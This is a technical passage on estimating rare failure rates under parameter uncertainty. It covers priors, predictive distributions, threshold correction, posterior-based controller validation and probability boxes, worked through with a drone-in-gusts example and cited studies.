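The two priors meant to express ignorance give medians that differ by a factor of 2.3, because a prior that is flat in σ² is not flat in σ. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) attributes such problems to a general difficulty in representing a lack of knowledge by a probability distribution. The two expert guesses give medians that differ by a factor of 13. With 200 gusts of the same average size, those medians would differ by a factor of only 1.4.

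The choice of prior also strongly affects estimates for events that never appear in the data. Troffaes and colleagues consider a system with four redundant components and estimate how many fail together when a failure occurs. In 35 of 36 recorded events, only one component failed, and in the other, two failed. A prior that expects all four to fail in 0.5% of events, with a weight of 10 observations, gives a posterior expectation of 0.11% for a failure of all four. Reducing the weight to 2 lowers this to 0.026%, while a uniform prior with a weight of 4 gives 2.5%, almost a hundred times as much. The estimated probability that only one component fails stays between 90% and 97%. Troffaes and colleagues call the variation between priors "somewhat alarming".

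When failures are simulated, the tester can measure this dependence with little extra computation. Chabridon (2020), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Management in Rare Event Probability Estimation*, gives the unknown parameter a distribution with fixed parameters of its own, called hyperparameters. In his example of a vibrating system with two masses, the uncertain mean of one force has a Gaussian distribution centred on 21.5 newtons, with a standard deviation of 10% of that value. He then differentiates the failure rate, averaged over this distribution, with respect to the hyperparameters. The calculation resembles the one for elasticity, except that it uses the score of the parameter's distribution. If that distribution is unbounded, the tester can compute the derivatives from the simulations already run. A bounded distribution requires one more probability estimate at each bound.

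### Sets of priors

Instead of defending one prior, an engineer can work with a set of priors, update each one and report the range of results. The statistician Peter Walley proposed this for categories in his imprecise Dirichlet model. In its simplest form, the weight s is fixed and the prior expectations t_j can take any values that add up to 1. The posterior expectation for category j then ranges from

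n_j / (N + s) to (n_j + s) / (N + s).

Before any data arrive, the probability that all four components fail together can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. After the 36 recorded events, with the usual prior weight of 2, it lies between 0 and 5.3%.

Troffaes and colleagues narrow this range with prior information. They let each t_j vary within limits and also let the weight s vary, because fixing it at 2 made the probabilities of unseen events fall too quickly. The largest s is the number of single-component failures in a row that the analyst would need to see before halving the upper probability of a multiple failure. The smallest s is the number of multiple failures in a row that would halve the lower probability of a single failure. With s between 1 and 10, and a prior expectation of at most 0.5% for a failure of all four components, the posterior expectation for that event lies between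 0 and 0.11%. Letting s vary also widens the range when the data conflict with the prior limits, so the analyst can see the disagreement.

The range of answers from a set of priors reflects only the disagreement among the priors in that set. The uniform prior gives 2.5%, far outside the range of 0 to 0.11%, because the limits on t_j exclude that prior. In a made-up but realistic record from Troffaes and colleagues, two power lines fail together three times in 12 years, or 0.25 times a year. National statistics suggest that double failures are less common, and all the priors in the set reflect this, so the expected rate ranges from 0.19 to 0.24 a year, which excludes the rate observed on the system itself. That may be reasonable if the three failures were bad luck, but the width of the range does not show that the range depends on this judgement.

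### Whether a probability can have a probability

Some theorists hold that a second-order distribution is meaningless. Pearl's 1987 workshop paper, *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, explains why. Probabilities normally apply to checkable statements, but once a coin has landed, nothing observable confirms that its probability of heads was 0.5. If probabilities are frequencies, a second-order probability would require counting how often a proportion occurs, which Pearl calls hopeless. If they are degrees of belief, a person has only one degree of belief in a statement at a time, and it is unclear what being uncertain about it would mean. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, name the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti among those who considered second-order distributions meaningless.

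Another objection is that the second-order distribution makes no difference. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg imagines a bet on whether the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. The bettor has a degree of belief in each way the die might be loaded, and each loading gives a probability for a two. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by the degrees of belief, gives a single probability, and the best bet depends only on that. Kyburg concludes that a joint distribution over loadings and outcomes is enough. Pearl adds that no bet on a single event could distinguish a person who believes in two levels of chance from one who believes in the equivalent single level.

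The replies treat the failure rate as a feature of the world. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) discusses failures of nuclear power plants and describes uncertainty about a "definitive number", which a person would adopt as the probability if they knew it. Mosleh and Bier argue that uncertainty about a probability is consistent with the subjective theory when it comes from uncertainty about the events on which the probability depends. The drone fits this description because its σ is a property of the wind at the site, which a longer record would reveal, and p(σ) can be calculated from σ. The 37% probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is therefore a belief about the wind, which the engineer could in principle check.

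On this reading, the calculation needs no new kind of probability. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) points out that standard probability theory already contains such quantities, in the form of conditional expectations. Kyburg's joint distribution over loadings and outcomes has the same form as the engineer's joint distribution over θ and x. His argument succeeds against a separate theory of higher-order probability, but it does not affect the posterior for the drone.

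Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one from a dishonest gambler, which has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 40% of the time, and a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 60% of the time. Both coins have an overall probability of heads of 0.5, but the gambler's coin has a spread around it, because learning how the coin was made would change that probability. The spread depends on which facts count as relevant, and choosing them is hard. If they included the exact physics of the toss, the probability would always be 0 or 1, as the drone's failure probability is once the gust is known. Pearl restricts the relevant facts to direct causes of the event and of any observations. For a failure rate, a more natural rule is to condition on whatever stays the same from episode to episode, which for the drone is σ. This is still a modeling assumption, and if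 the wind changed over the years, there would be no single rate for the posterior to describe.

This difficulty is greater for structural engineers, because most buildings are unique. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* says that the data are too scarce to interpret buildings' failure probabilities as frequencies, but accepts that interpretation conditional on a given set of statistical models. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the question is still under discussion after more than 50 years of use. The frequency interpretation has firmer support for an autonomous agent that repeats its task thousands of times.

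Mosleh and Bier's defence does not cover every second-order distribution. They find that "cognitive imprecision", a person's inability to determine their own belief precisely, does not fit the axioms of subjective probability. An expert who gives a range for σ because wind records are short is uncertain about the wind. But if the expert gives a range for the failure rate because no number feels right, the range may reflect only hesitation, and a distribution fitted to it would have no clear meaning.

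*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* raises the further objection that if the first-level probabilities are uncertain, there is no obvious reason for the second-level ones to be certain. Adding a third level only moves the question up. At some level the analyst must either accept a definite distribution, by using a single prior, or leave the choice open within a set of priors. De Finetti might have approved of neither, since Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, describe his few remarks on imprecise probabilities as mostly critical. The drone's table suggests that the objection matters a great deal with 20 gusts and much less with 200.

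Whether the spread of the distribution is worth describing depends on how it will be used. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) argues that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has no value for decisions. This is true of a single bet, where only the mean of the distribution matters, as Howard also holds. According to Mosleh and Bier, the spread can matter when the quantity of interest is not linear in the probability. An example is a rule that approves the drone only if there is at least a 90% probability that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The posterior probability is 63%, so the drone fails the test, although the plug-in estimate of its failure rate is about a third of the limit.

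The spread also indicates how much new data could change the estimate. Kyburg recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage felt surer of some probabilities than of others, but thought the feeling useful only as a guide to revising them. That guidance can help an engineer decide whether to record more wind. If the next recorded gust had a strength of 3, the drone's plug-in estimate would rise from 3.2 to 33 in 100,000. If the original estimate had come from 20,000 gusts, the same observation would raise it by about a third of one per cent.

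## Averaging the failure rate over the posterior

Someone who bets on whether the drone will fail in its next episode needs only one number, the mean of the distribution over its failure rate. This mean is the predictive failure rate. It averages the conditional failure rate p(θ) over the posterior π(θ | D), where D stands for the recorded disturbances:

p(failure | D) = ∫ p(θ) π(θ | D) dθ.

The same number is also the failure rate under one particular disturbance model. Since p(θ) is an integral over disturbances, the formula contains two integrals, one over x and one over θ. Nothing inside them is negative, so they can change places:

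p(failure | D) = ∫ 1[x causes a failure] m(x | D) dx, where m(x | D) = ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ | D) dθ.

The function m(x | D) is the posterior predictive distribution of the disturbance. It averages the models p(x | θ) over θ, weighting each by its posterior probability, and describes what an engineer should expect of the next disturbance given only the data D. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* derives the same result from the law of total expectation.

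The swap also shows how to simulate the predictive rate. For each episode, the tester draws θ from the posterior, draws the disturbances from p(x | θ), runs the agent and records whether it fails. The fraction of episodes that fail estimates the predictive rate. If an episode has many steps, the tester keeps the same θ for all of them, because the standard deviation of the wind at a site does not change from one second to the next. Chabridon compares this single loop with a nested one, which estimates p(θ) separately for each sampled θ. The nested loop had the smaller variance and also gives the distribution of p(θ). The single loop gives only the mean, but it needs only one set of simulations.

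### The drone's predictive failure rate

For the drone, no simulation is necessary. Under the prior proportional to 1/σ, the posterior makes σ² equal to 20/W, where W is a chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom. A gust is σ times a standard normal variable z, so the next gust is

x = z · √(20/W) = z / √(W/20).

This is the definition of Student's t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. Such a variable exceeds 4 with probability 0.00035, or 35 failures in 100,000 episodes, which is 11 times the plug-in estimate of 3.2.

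The gusts are still Gaussian in this calculation. The predictive distribution has heavier tails only because the engineer does not know which Gaussian the gusts follow, and with more data it approaches the fitted Gaussian. The table gives the predictive rate for records of different lengths, all with an average squared gust of 1, so the plug-in estimate is the same in every row.

| Gusts recorded | Predictive failures per 100,000 episodes | Multiple of the plug-in estimate |
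|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 | 40 |
| 20 | 35 | 11 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.3 | 1.04 |

The ratio of the predictive rate to the plug-in estimate grows quickly as failures become rarer. If the drone failed only above 6 instead of 4, the plug-in estimate would be 1 in a billion, but the predictive rate after 20 gusts would be about 3.6 in a million, more than 3,000 times as high. A Gaussian fit to so few gusts therefore cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion episodes, even if the gusts really are Gaussian.

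### Why averaging usually raises a small failure rate

Suppose σ could only be 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. The average of the two failure rates found earlier, 0.44 and 13.8 in 100,000, is 7.1 in 100,000. This is higher than the plug-in estimate of 3.2 because the rate can fall by at most 3.2 but can rise by much more.

The general condition is convexity. A function is convex where its graph bends upwards, so that a straight line between two points on the graph lies above the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input. The slope of the drone's failure rate increases with σ until σ reaches 4/√2, or 2.83, where the failure rate is 7.9%, and decreases beyond that. The curve is therefore convex over the whole range in which failures are reasonably rare.

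A small part of the rise from 3.2 to 35 in 100,000 occurs because the posterior is skewed towards large values, so its mean for σ is 1.04 rather than 1. The failure rate at σ = 1.04 is 6 in 100,000. Convexity accounts for the rest of the increase, from 6 to 35.

Averaging can also lower a failure rate. For a sailing robot that stalls unless the gust exceeds 1, the plug-in estimate of the failure rate is 84.1% and the predictive rate is 83.5%. Success is the less common event here, and averaging raises its probability.

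Averaging can lower the estimate even when failures are rare. Suppose a drone resonates, and therefore fails, only when the gust lies in a very narrow band around 1. Its failure rate is proportional to the Gaussian density at 1, which is (1/σ) · φ(1/σ). This density is greatest at the fitted value, σ = 1, so averaging over the posterior lowers the estimate. The reduction is 2.4%, however narrow the band is. Whether averaging raises the estimate depends on whether failures lie in the tail, where a wider distribution of disturbances makes them much more common.

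### Where the average comes from

Much of the drone's predictive failure rate of 35 in 100,000 comes from improbable values of σ. The posterior probability that the variance σ² exceeds 2 is only 3.2%, but the failure rate in that region averages about 5 in 1,000, so the region contributes 16 of the 35 failures per 100,000, or 47%. As a result, the posterior probability that the drone's actual failure rate is below the predictive rate is 81%.

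The 20 gusts provide little evidence about whether σ² exceeds 2. If σ² were 2, a record as calm as this one would still occur about once in 31 attempts, so the prior strongly influences this part of the posterior. If an engineer knew from weather records that σ² cannot exceed 2 and cut off the prior there, the average failure rate would be 19 in 100,000. A prior that treats every value of σ² as equally likely gives 66. The two expert guesses from earlier, 0.7 and 1.5, give 14 and 73. With 200 gusts, the probability that σ² exceeds 2 is less than one in a billion, and this dependence on the prior disappears.

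Averaging over the posterior does not correct for a wrong choice of distribution family. The average covers only Gaussians, so it allows for an error in σ but not for a heavier tail in the wind itself. If the gusts followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1, failures would still occur at five times the predictive rate.

### A mix of tasks

The drone's failure rate is a strongly curved function of its parameter. Some agents have a failure rate that is exactly linear in the parameters, and for these, averaging has a different effect. A common case is an agent that receives several types of task. Let s_k be the share of tasks that belong to type k and f_k the agent's failure rate on that type. The failure rate on a randomly chosen task is

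p(s) = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

The shares take the place of θ. They describe the agent's surroundings, as σ describes the wind, and the engineer must estimate them from a log of past use.

Suppose an office agent handles lookups, edits and bulk deletions, and that a log of 1,000 tasks contains 900 lookups, 99 edits and 1 deletion. Its failure rates on the three types are known:

| Task type | Logged tasks | Failure rate | Contribution to the total, per million tasks |
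|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 900 | 1 in a million | 0.90 |
| Edit | 99 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 |
| Bulk deletion | 1 | 1 in 100 | 10.0 |

The plug-in estimate is 11.9 failures per million tasks, and 84% of it comes from a task that appears once in the log.

Because p(s) is linear, its average over the posterior equals its value at the average shares, so the spread of the posterior does not affect the average failure rate. If the prior adds nothing to the counts, the average shares are the logged fractions, and the predictive rate is exactly the plug-in estimate of 11.9 per million. This remains true if the failure rates f_k are also uncertain, provided that the evidence about them is independent of the evidence about the shares. The average of each product s_k·f_k is then the product of the two averages.

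The estimate is still imprecise. The share of deletions is estimated from one record, and its 90% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.3%. The resulting interval for the total failure rate runs from 2.4 to 32 per million, a factor of 13, compared with about 6,000 for the drone. To reduce the relative standard error to 10%, the engineer would need about 70 deletions in the log, which would take about 70,000 tasks.

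The prior can still shift the mean. A uniform prior adds one imaginary task of each type, which doubles the count of deletions from one to two and raises the predictive rate to 21.8 per million. This increase comes from a change in the estimated share of deletions, whereas most of the increase for the drone would remain even if the average σ were exactly 1. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, with its usual weight of two observations, leaves the types of the imaginary tasks open. Its predictive rate ranges from 11.9 per million if both are lookups to 31.8 per million if both are deletions.

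Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply this model to systems built from several language-model agents in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Their method propagates the resulting range of shares to the failure rate of the whole system, but their case study does not. They tested three language models that read web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and voted on which hazard statements apply to a substance. They set the shares by hand, at 20% for substances with one hazard statement and 80% for substances with several. They could not have read these shares directly from a log of past requests, because the number of hazard statements for a substance is unknown until the system or a person looks it up.

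They tested how much the shares matter. With fixed shares, the range for the system's failure probability was 0.0264 wide because of limited evidence about the models. Letting the share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35% widened it to 0.0382, so limited evidence about the models was the larger source of uncertainty. For the office agent, the mix of task types is the larger source, because its failure rates differ by a factor of 10,000 between types. In the chemical study, the upper estimates for the two groups differ by a factor of about two, so changing the mix has much less effect.

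Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that engineers should estimate such mixes from each user group's records, and use ranges where they cannot justify exact frequencies. Zhao notes that the records may contain few examples of important types of task, which is the difficulty with the single deletion. Zhao proposes collecting extra data on rare but consequential tasks and correcting for the oversampling. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not test it.

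### Thresholds set from a fitted distribution

The predictive rate is an average over beliefs about σ, but for some designs it is also an observable frequency, which matters to engineers who do not accept priors. In *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010) consider a designer who chooses a threshold that a random quantity will exceed with a small target probability, such as the height of a flood defence, the size of a stock of antiviral drugs, or an insurer's capital. The designer fits a distribution to past data and sets the threshold at the corresponding percentile of the fitted distribution.

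The threshold depends on the data, so it is itself random. Some designers will happen to see calm data and set it too low, and others will set it too high. The two errors do not cancel, because a threshold that is too low adds more failures than one that is too high prevents. Gerrard and Tsanakas calculate the failure rate that results on average over many designers, each with their own data. For a Gaussian with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation, they find:

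| Target failure probability | Actual, with 10 observations | Actual, with 20 observations | Actual, with 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.12% | 1.53% | 1.10% |
| 0.5% | 1.38% | 0.90% | 0.57% |
| 0.1% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 0.13% |

These figures do not depend on the true standard deviation. If it doubles, the next observation and the fitted threshold both double on average, so the chance that the observation exceeds the threshold stays the same. The same argument covers any distribution whose unknown parameters only shift or stretch it, and any increasing transformation of such a distribution. A heavy tail therefore does not necessarily make the problem worse. For example, the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution is an increasing transformation of the light-tailed exponential, so the two give identical results when each has one unknown parameter.

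The actual failure rate depends on how many parameters are unknown. With 20 observations and a target of 0.1%, a Gaussian gives an actual rate of 0.29% when only the standard deviation is unknown and 0.42% when the mean is also unknown. The rate also depends on how the designer fits the distribution. For a Weibull distribution with 10 observations and the same target, maximum likelihood gives 3.2%, while a method based on weighted averages of the ordered data gives 1.3%.

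The drone is a special case of this result. Suppose many engineers each record 20 gusts at their own site and build a controller that withstands gusts up to four times their own estimate of σ. Each would calculate a failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000. Across all their drones, the actual rate would be 35 in 100,000, because the next gust divided by the estimated σ follows a Student t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. This actual rate equals the predictive rate, but deriving it doesn't require a prior.

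The agreement depends on the controllers being designed in proportion to the estimate. If the drone's motors set the limit of 4 and the engineer only estimates how often gusts exceed it, the predictive rate is still an average over the posterior, but it may not equal the long-run failure frequency across designers.

Gerrard and Tsanakas offer two corrections. The first is to aim for a failure probability below the required one, by an amount that depends on the number of observations. For an exponential distribution with 10 observations, a designer who needs 0.1% must aim for about 0.005%. The second is to keep the required probability but take the percentile from the predictive distribution. With a prior proportional to 1/σ, this achieves the required rate exactly, whatever the true parameters are. Other priors do not achieve it. For example, with a flat prior on the scale of an exponential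 distribution, 10 observations and a requirement of 0.1%, failures occur in only 0.046% of cases, which is safer than necessary and costs more.

For the drone, both corrections lead to the same design. To achieve 3.2 failures in 100,000 after recording 20 gusts, the controller must withstand gusts up to 5.04, about a quarter stronger than the plug-in calculation suggests. An engineer using the fitted Gaussian would have to aim for about 2.4 failures in 10 million.

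Gerrard and Tsanakas recommend the predictive distribution to financial regulators, largely for practical reasons. A regulator can set a single required probability for every firm and leave the calculation to the firms, whereas the other correction requires the regulator to set a separate target for each firm and know its data in detail. They note that their results may be a best case, since they assume the designer knows the family of distributions.

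### Validating a controller on scenarios drawn from the posterior

The failure rate of a controller for a real system can rarely be calculated from a formula. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to estimate the same average in such cases. It starts with a system model that has unknown parameters and a prior over them, then updates the prior using past inputs and measurements. Because the measurements do not show the system's full state, a sampling algorithm draws the parameters and hidden states together from their joint posterior.

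Each draw becomes a scenario consisting of one set of parameters, one possible current state, and random noise for the whole planning period. The tester runs the controller on K scenarios that were not used to design it and counts how many violate the safety requirement. If V of them do, the tester finds the largest failure probability δ at which a count of V or lower has probability at least β. This δ is a standard upper confidence limit for a proportion, so the failure rate is certified to be at most δ with confidence 1 − β.

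The failure rate in this certificate is the predictive one, which averages over the parameters, the hidden current state and the future noise, given the data already collected. The confidence level refers only to the random choice of scenarios. If the tester repeated the validation many times with the same data, the bound would hold in at least a fraction 1 − β of the repetitions. More scenarios therefore tighten the bound on the average failure rate but do not narrow the posterior.

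A tester who drew 5,000 scenarios from the drone's posterior would expect one or two failures. If two occurred, the certificate would bound the predictive failure rate at 2.2 in 1,000 with 99.9% confidence. But the posterior still gives a probability of about 3% that the drone's actual failure rate is higher than that. The certificate is correct, since the predictive rate is only 0.35 in 1,000, but it doesn't give 99.9% confidence about the failure rate of this particular drone.

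Lefringhausen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated indoor farm that grows tomatoes. The controller sets temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide each day, and a plan fails if the harvest falls below 8 kilograms per square metre. In each of 200 runs, they drew a true crop from the prior, recorded 75 days of noisy growth measurements, and planned the remaining 25 days. They accepted a plan only if the certificate bounded its failure probability at 5%, using 5,000 scenarios per validation and 99.9% confidence.

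The method certified a plan in 155 runs, and none of these plans failed. A planner that used the same data but treated the average parameters as the true ones found a plan in 191 runs, and 119 of those plans missed the target. It aimed for the target with no margin, so modest estimation errors could cause failure. A third planner, which ignored the 75 days of measurements and drew its scenarios from the prior, certified no plans. The method's certified plans had a median cost 24% above that of a planner with perfect knowledge of the crop and its future noise.

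The method certified no plan in the other 45 runs, including 8 in which even the planner with perfect knowledge found none. This is useful because the operator learns of the problem before the harvest and can lower the target.

The test supports the method under the method's own assumptions, including that the true system is drawn from the prior. Every simulated crop came from the prior that the planner used, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the prior is wrong or when the real crop does not follow the assumed growth model. The guarantee also covers only one plan at a time. If the controller replans every few days, each plan has its own certificate, but the certificates together do not cover the whole period unless the tester divides the allowed risk among them.

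## Bounding the failure rate with probability boxes

An average over a posterior requires a prior, and engineers sometimes have nothing to base one on. A data sheet may give only guaranteed limits on the standard deviation of a sensor's error, or an expert may give a range for the wind without saying which values are more likely. Engineers can then carry the limits through the calculation and report the lowest and highest failure rates compatible with them.

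### The objection to a uniform prior

A common shortcut is to give every value in the range the same probability and simulate as usual. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes asking a mailing list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two quantities, A and B, when all that is known is that A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and B lies between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 respondents answered that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, and most of these drew A and B from uniform distributions and multiplied the results.

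The simulation gives the same range but puts most of the probability in the middle. The top seventh of the range, from 0.18 to 0.2, gets only 2.6% because both quantities must be high at once. Nothing in the problem supports this figure, since A might always be 0.4 and B always 0.5, which would make the product 0.2 every time. The answer becomes more sharply peaked as the number of unknown quantities grows, even though the analyst knows less.

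The shortcut also distorts results when some quantities are unknown and others vary randomly. Suppose that A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, while B varies randomly around a median of 5 with a known lognormal distribution. With a uniform distribution for A, the product falls below 1 in about 15% of cases. But the figure is 50% if A is really 0.2, and 2% if A is 0.3.

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argue that analysts should treat ignorance and variability separately, and that second-order Monte Carlo, which draws the unknown parameters from a distribution, often requires unjustified assumptions. Their argument depends on interpreting probabilities as frequencies, which Ferson concedes most probabilists no longer do. If probability measures belief, a uniform distribution can honestly describe what an analyst thinks, and so can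 the peaked distribution that results from multiplying uniform variables. Ferson replies that a public health authority needs to know how often harm will occur, and that one analyst's beliefs are no substitute for this.

How to treat a parameter's range when estimating a failure rate depends on where the range came from. The drone's 90% interval for σ runs from 0.80 to 1.36, but the 20 recorded gusts are nearly five times as probable if σ is 1 as if it is 1.36. An engineer who kept only the interval would lose that information. The limits on a data sheet don't show which values between them are more plausible, so the objection to a uniform prior is strong there.

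### Parametric and distribution-free boxes

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that enclose an unknown cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that a disturbance is at most x:

F_low(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_high(x) for every x.

A parametric p-box assumes a family of distributions and lets the parameters θ range over a set Θ. Its boundary curves are the smallest and largest values that the family allows at each point:

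F_low(x) = min F(x | θ) and F_high(x) = max F(x | θ), over all θ in Θ.

For zero-mean Gaussian gusts with σ between 0.80 and 1.36, the curves show that between 93.0% and 99.4% of gusts are below 2. The upper curve follows σ = 1.36 for negative gusts and σ = 0.80 for positive ones, and the lower curve does the reverse, so neither curve is Gaussian.

A distribution-free p-box, or free p-box, is defined by the two curves alone. It includes every distribution that fits between them, including skewed ones and ones with sudden jumps.

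Engineers can build boxes from many kinds of evidence. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, describe five routes:

- assuming a distribution shape with uncertain parameters;
- calculating the quantity from others that are easier to estimate;
- updating a set of priors with a set of likelihoods;
- using known constraints, such as a range or a variance;
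- collecting measurements.

*Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2016) also describes ways to combine expert judgments. If each expert draws a complete distribution curve, the box can be the envelope of all the curves, which contains the true curve only if that curve lies between the experts' curves. If each expert gives an interval, the analyst can weight the experts by credibility and build one cumulative curve from the lower ends of the intervals and another from the upper ends. This second method treats the experts' disagreement as real variation in the quantity.

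The choice of route matters a great deal for rare failures. The table gives bounds on the drone's failure rate under different assumptions.

| What the engineer assumes | Lowest rate per 100,000 episodes | Highest rate per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean Gaussian, σ from 0.80 to 1.36 (90% interval from 20 gusts) | 0.027 | 160 |
| Zero-mean Gaussian, σ from 0.71 to 1.64 (99% interval from 20 gusts) | 0.00077 | 740 |
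| Any distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0 | 5,900 |
| Any distribution within 95% Kolmogorov-Smirnov limits for 20 gusts | 0 | 29,000 |

The third row uses the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a variable with a given variance exceeds a threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov limits in the last row form a band around the fraction of recorded gusts below each strength. With 20 gusts, none of them above 4, the band extends 29 percentage points either side, and it is as wide in the tail as in the middle. Narrowing it to 3.2 in 100,000 either side would take about 1.8 billion gusts.

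A free box can therefore still depend on an assumed family. If an engineer draws its boundary curves to enclose Gaussians with σ between 0.80 and 1.36, every distribution inside it has tails about as thin as Gaussian tails. The Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1 gives a failure rate of about 1.8 in 1,000, just above the box's upper bound of 1.6 in 1,000.

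### Searching over parameters or over outcomes

With a parametric box, the tester searches for the smallest and largest values of p(θ) over Θ. Each step chooses a θ, estimates p(θ) by simulation and uses the result to choose the next θ, so every step repeats the computation needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The drone example needs no search, because the two ends of the interval for σ give the bounds.

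A free box has no short list of parameters to search, so the tester samples intervals instead. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random number c between 0 and 1 for each disturbance.
2. Find the disturbance values at which the upper and lower boundary curves reach c. They are the ends of an interval.
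3. Search all combinations of values in these intervals for the best and the worst outcome.
4. Repeat many times. The upper bound on the failure rate is the fraction of draws whose worst outcome is a failure, and the lower bound is the fraction whose best outcome is a failure.

For example, c = 0.999 gives the drone a gust between 2.5 and 4.2. The worst gust in this interval causes a failure and the best does not, so the draw counts towards the upper bound only. An older version of the method cuts every box into slices and tries all combinations. With 20 slices for each of ten disturbances, it would have to try about 10 trillion combinations and run two searches for each.

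For the drone, both algorithms give the same bounds, because failure depends only on whether the gust exceeds 4, and both kinds of box have the same limits at that point. Their bounds differ when failures occur only within a band of gust values, as with the drone that resonates. Suppose it fails when the gust is between 1 and 1.1. Every Gaussian with σ between 0.80 and 1.36 gives a failure rate between 2.1% and 2.3%. The free box allows anything from 0 to 14.7%, because a distribution inside it can put no probability in the band or concentrate it there.

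The boxes can also disagree when stronger disturbances always make failure more likely. For example, a drone might drift off its post when 100 independent gusts add up to more than 40. The plug-in estimate is again 3.2 in 100,000 and the parametric box's upper limit is again 1.6 in 1,000, but the free box's upper limit is about 5%. The free box includes skewed distributions in which strong gusts blow mostly one way, and this small bias accumulates over 100 steps. An engineer who believes the wind has no preferred direction should therefore not rely on the boundary curves alone, because they leave out that information.

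Schöbi and Sudret compared the two kinds of box on three problems, using the same boundary curves for both kinds in each problem. All figures are failures per 100,000.

| Problem | Parametric box | Free box |
|---|---|---|
| Test function of two variables | 15.7 to 1,140 | 7.8 to 1,270 |
| Mass on two springs, pushed by a force | 242 to 904 | 71 to 1,630 |
| Truss carrying seven loads | 24.9 to 7,620 | 22.1 to 9,220 |

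Schöbi and Sudret attribute the gap for the spring system to its non-monotone response, and say that the two boxes would agree if the response were monotone. This holds when only the mean of each disturbance is uncertain, because the boundary curves then belong to the assumed family. But the truss responds monotonically to its loads, and its bounds still differ because the standard deviations are uncertain too. Its boundary curves join pieces of different distributions, so no single member of the family matches them.

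### Dependence between disturbances

Free-box sampling as described draws a separate c for each disturbance, so it assumes that the disturbances are independent. In an example from Ferson, two lognormal quantities have medians of 2 and 5. The probability that their product exceeds 14 is 6.5% if they are independent, but it can be anything from 0 to 25% if nothing is known about their dependence. Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 does not cover the full range, because correlation describes only one simple kind of dependence.

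The bounds come from the Fréchet inequalities. For two events E and F,

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F)).

Suppose an agent crashes only if its camera and its radar both fail, and each fails in 1 episode in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the crash rate is one in a million. But it could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the sensors always fail together, for instance because heavy rain disables both. In such a case, evidence about what the sensors have in common guards against a wrong estimate much better than an interval on each sensor's failure rate.

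When the parameters are related, searching every combination within their separate intervals includes pairs that the data may make implausible, such as the highest mean with the largest standard deviation. The resulting bounds are safe but wider than necessary.

### Why an agent's response makes the search hard

If the failure rate only rises or only falls as each parameter increases, its extremes lie at the corners of Θ. Agents often don't behave this way. For example, a drone might survive a severe gust by landing when it detects one, yet crash in a moderate gust. The failure rate can then rise and fall again as σ increases, so checking only the ends of the interval may miss the maximum.

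In the spring system, the mean of the force could lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, and a push in either direction could cause failure. The failure rate was lowest with the mean near zero, so checking only the ends of the range would have missed the minimum.

An incomplete search gives bounds that are too narrow, so the reported worst case is too optimistic. Schöbi and Sudret compared their result for the truss with an earlier analysis that sampled the parameters at random. The random search gave 320 to 2,370 failures per 100,000, while their optimiser found 26.4 to 7,620, close to the reference values in the table above. Each of the seven loads had an uncertain mean and standard deviation, and the worst case required all 14 values at their upper ends. Random draws almost never come close to this, for the same reason that the uniform distributions made extreme products look improbable.

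Schöbi and Sudret reduced the computation by replacing the simulator with a fast statistical approximation, which they refined near the boundary between safety and failure. For the truss, each bound took 118 to 142 runs of the original model, compared with 10 million for the reference calculation. Their problems had two, six and seven varying inputs. An agent that meets noise at every step can have hundreds, and an approximation that works for seven inputs may not work for that many.

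Crespo, Giesy and Kenny bound the failure probability without a search when the requirements are polynomials in the uncertain quantities. They rewrite each polynomial as a Bernstein expansion, which gives intervals that enclose all possible failure probabilities, and they can also locate sets that contain the best and worst parameter values. A tester who can only run the agent as a black box has no such polynomial.

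### Five answers to one problem

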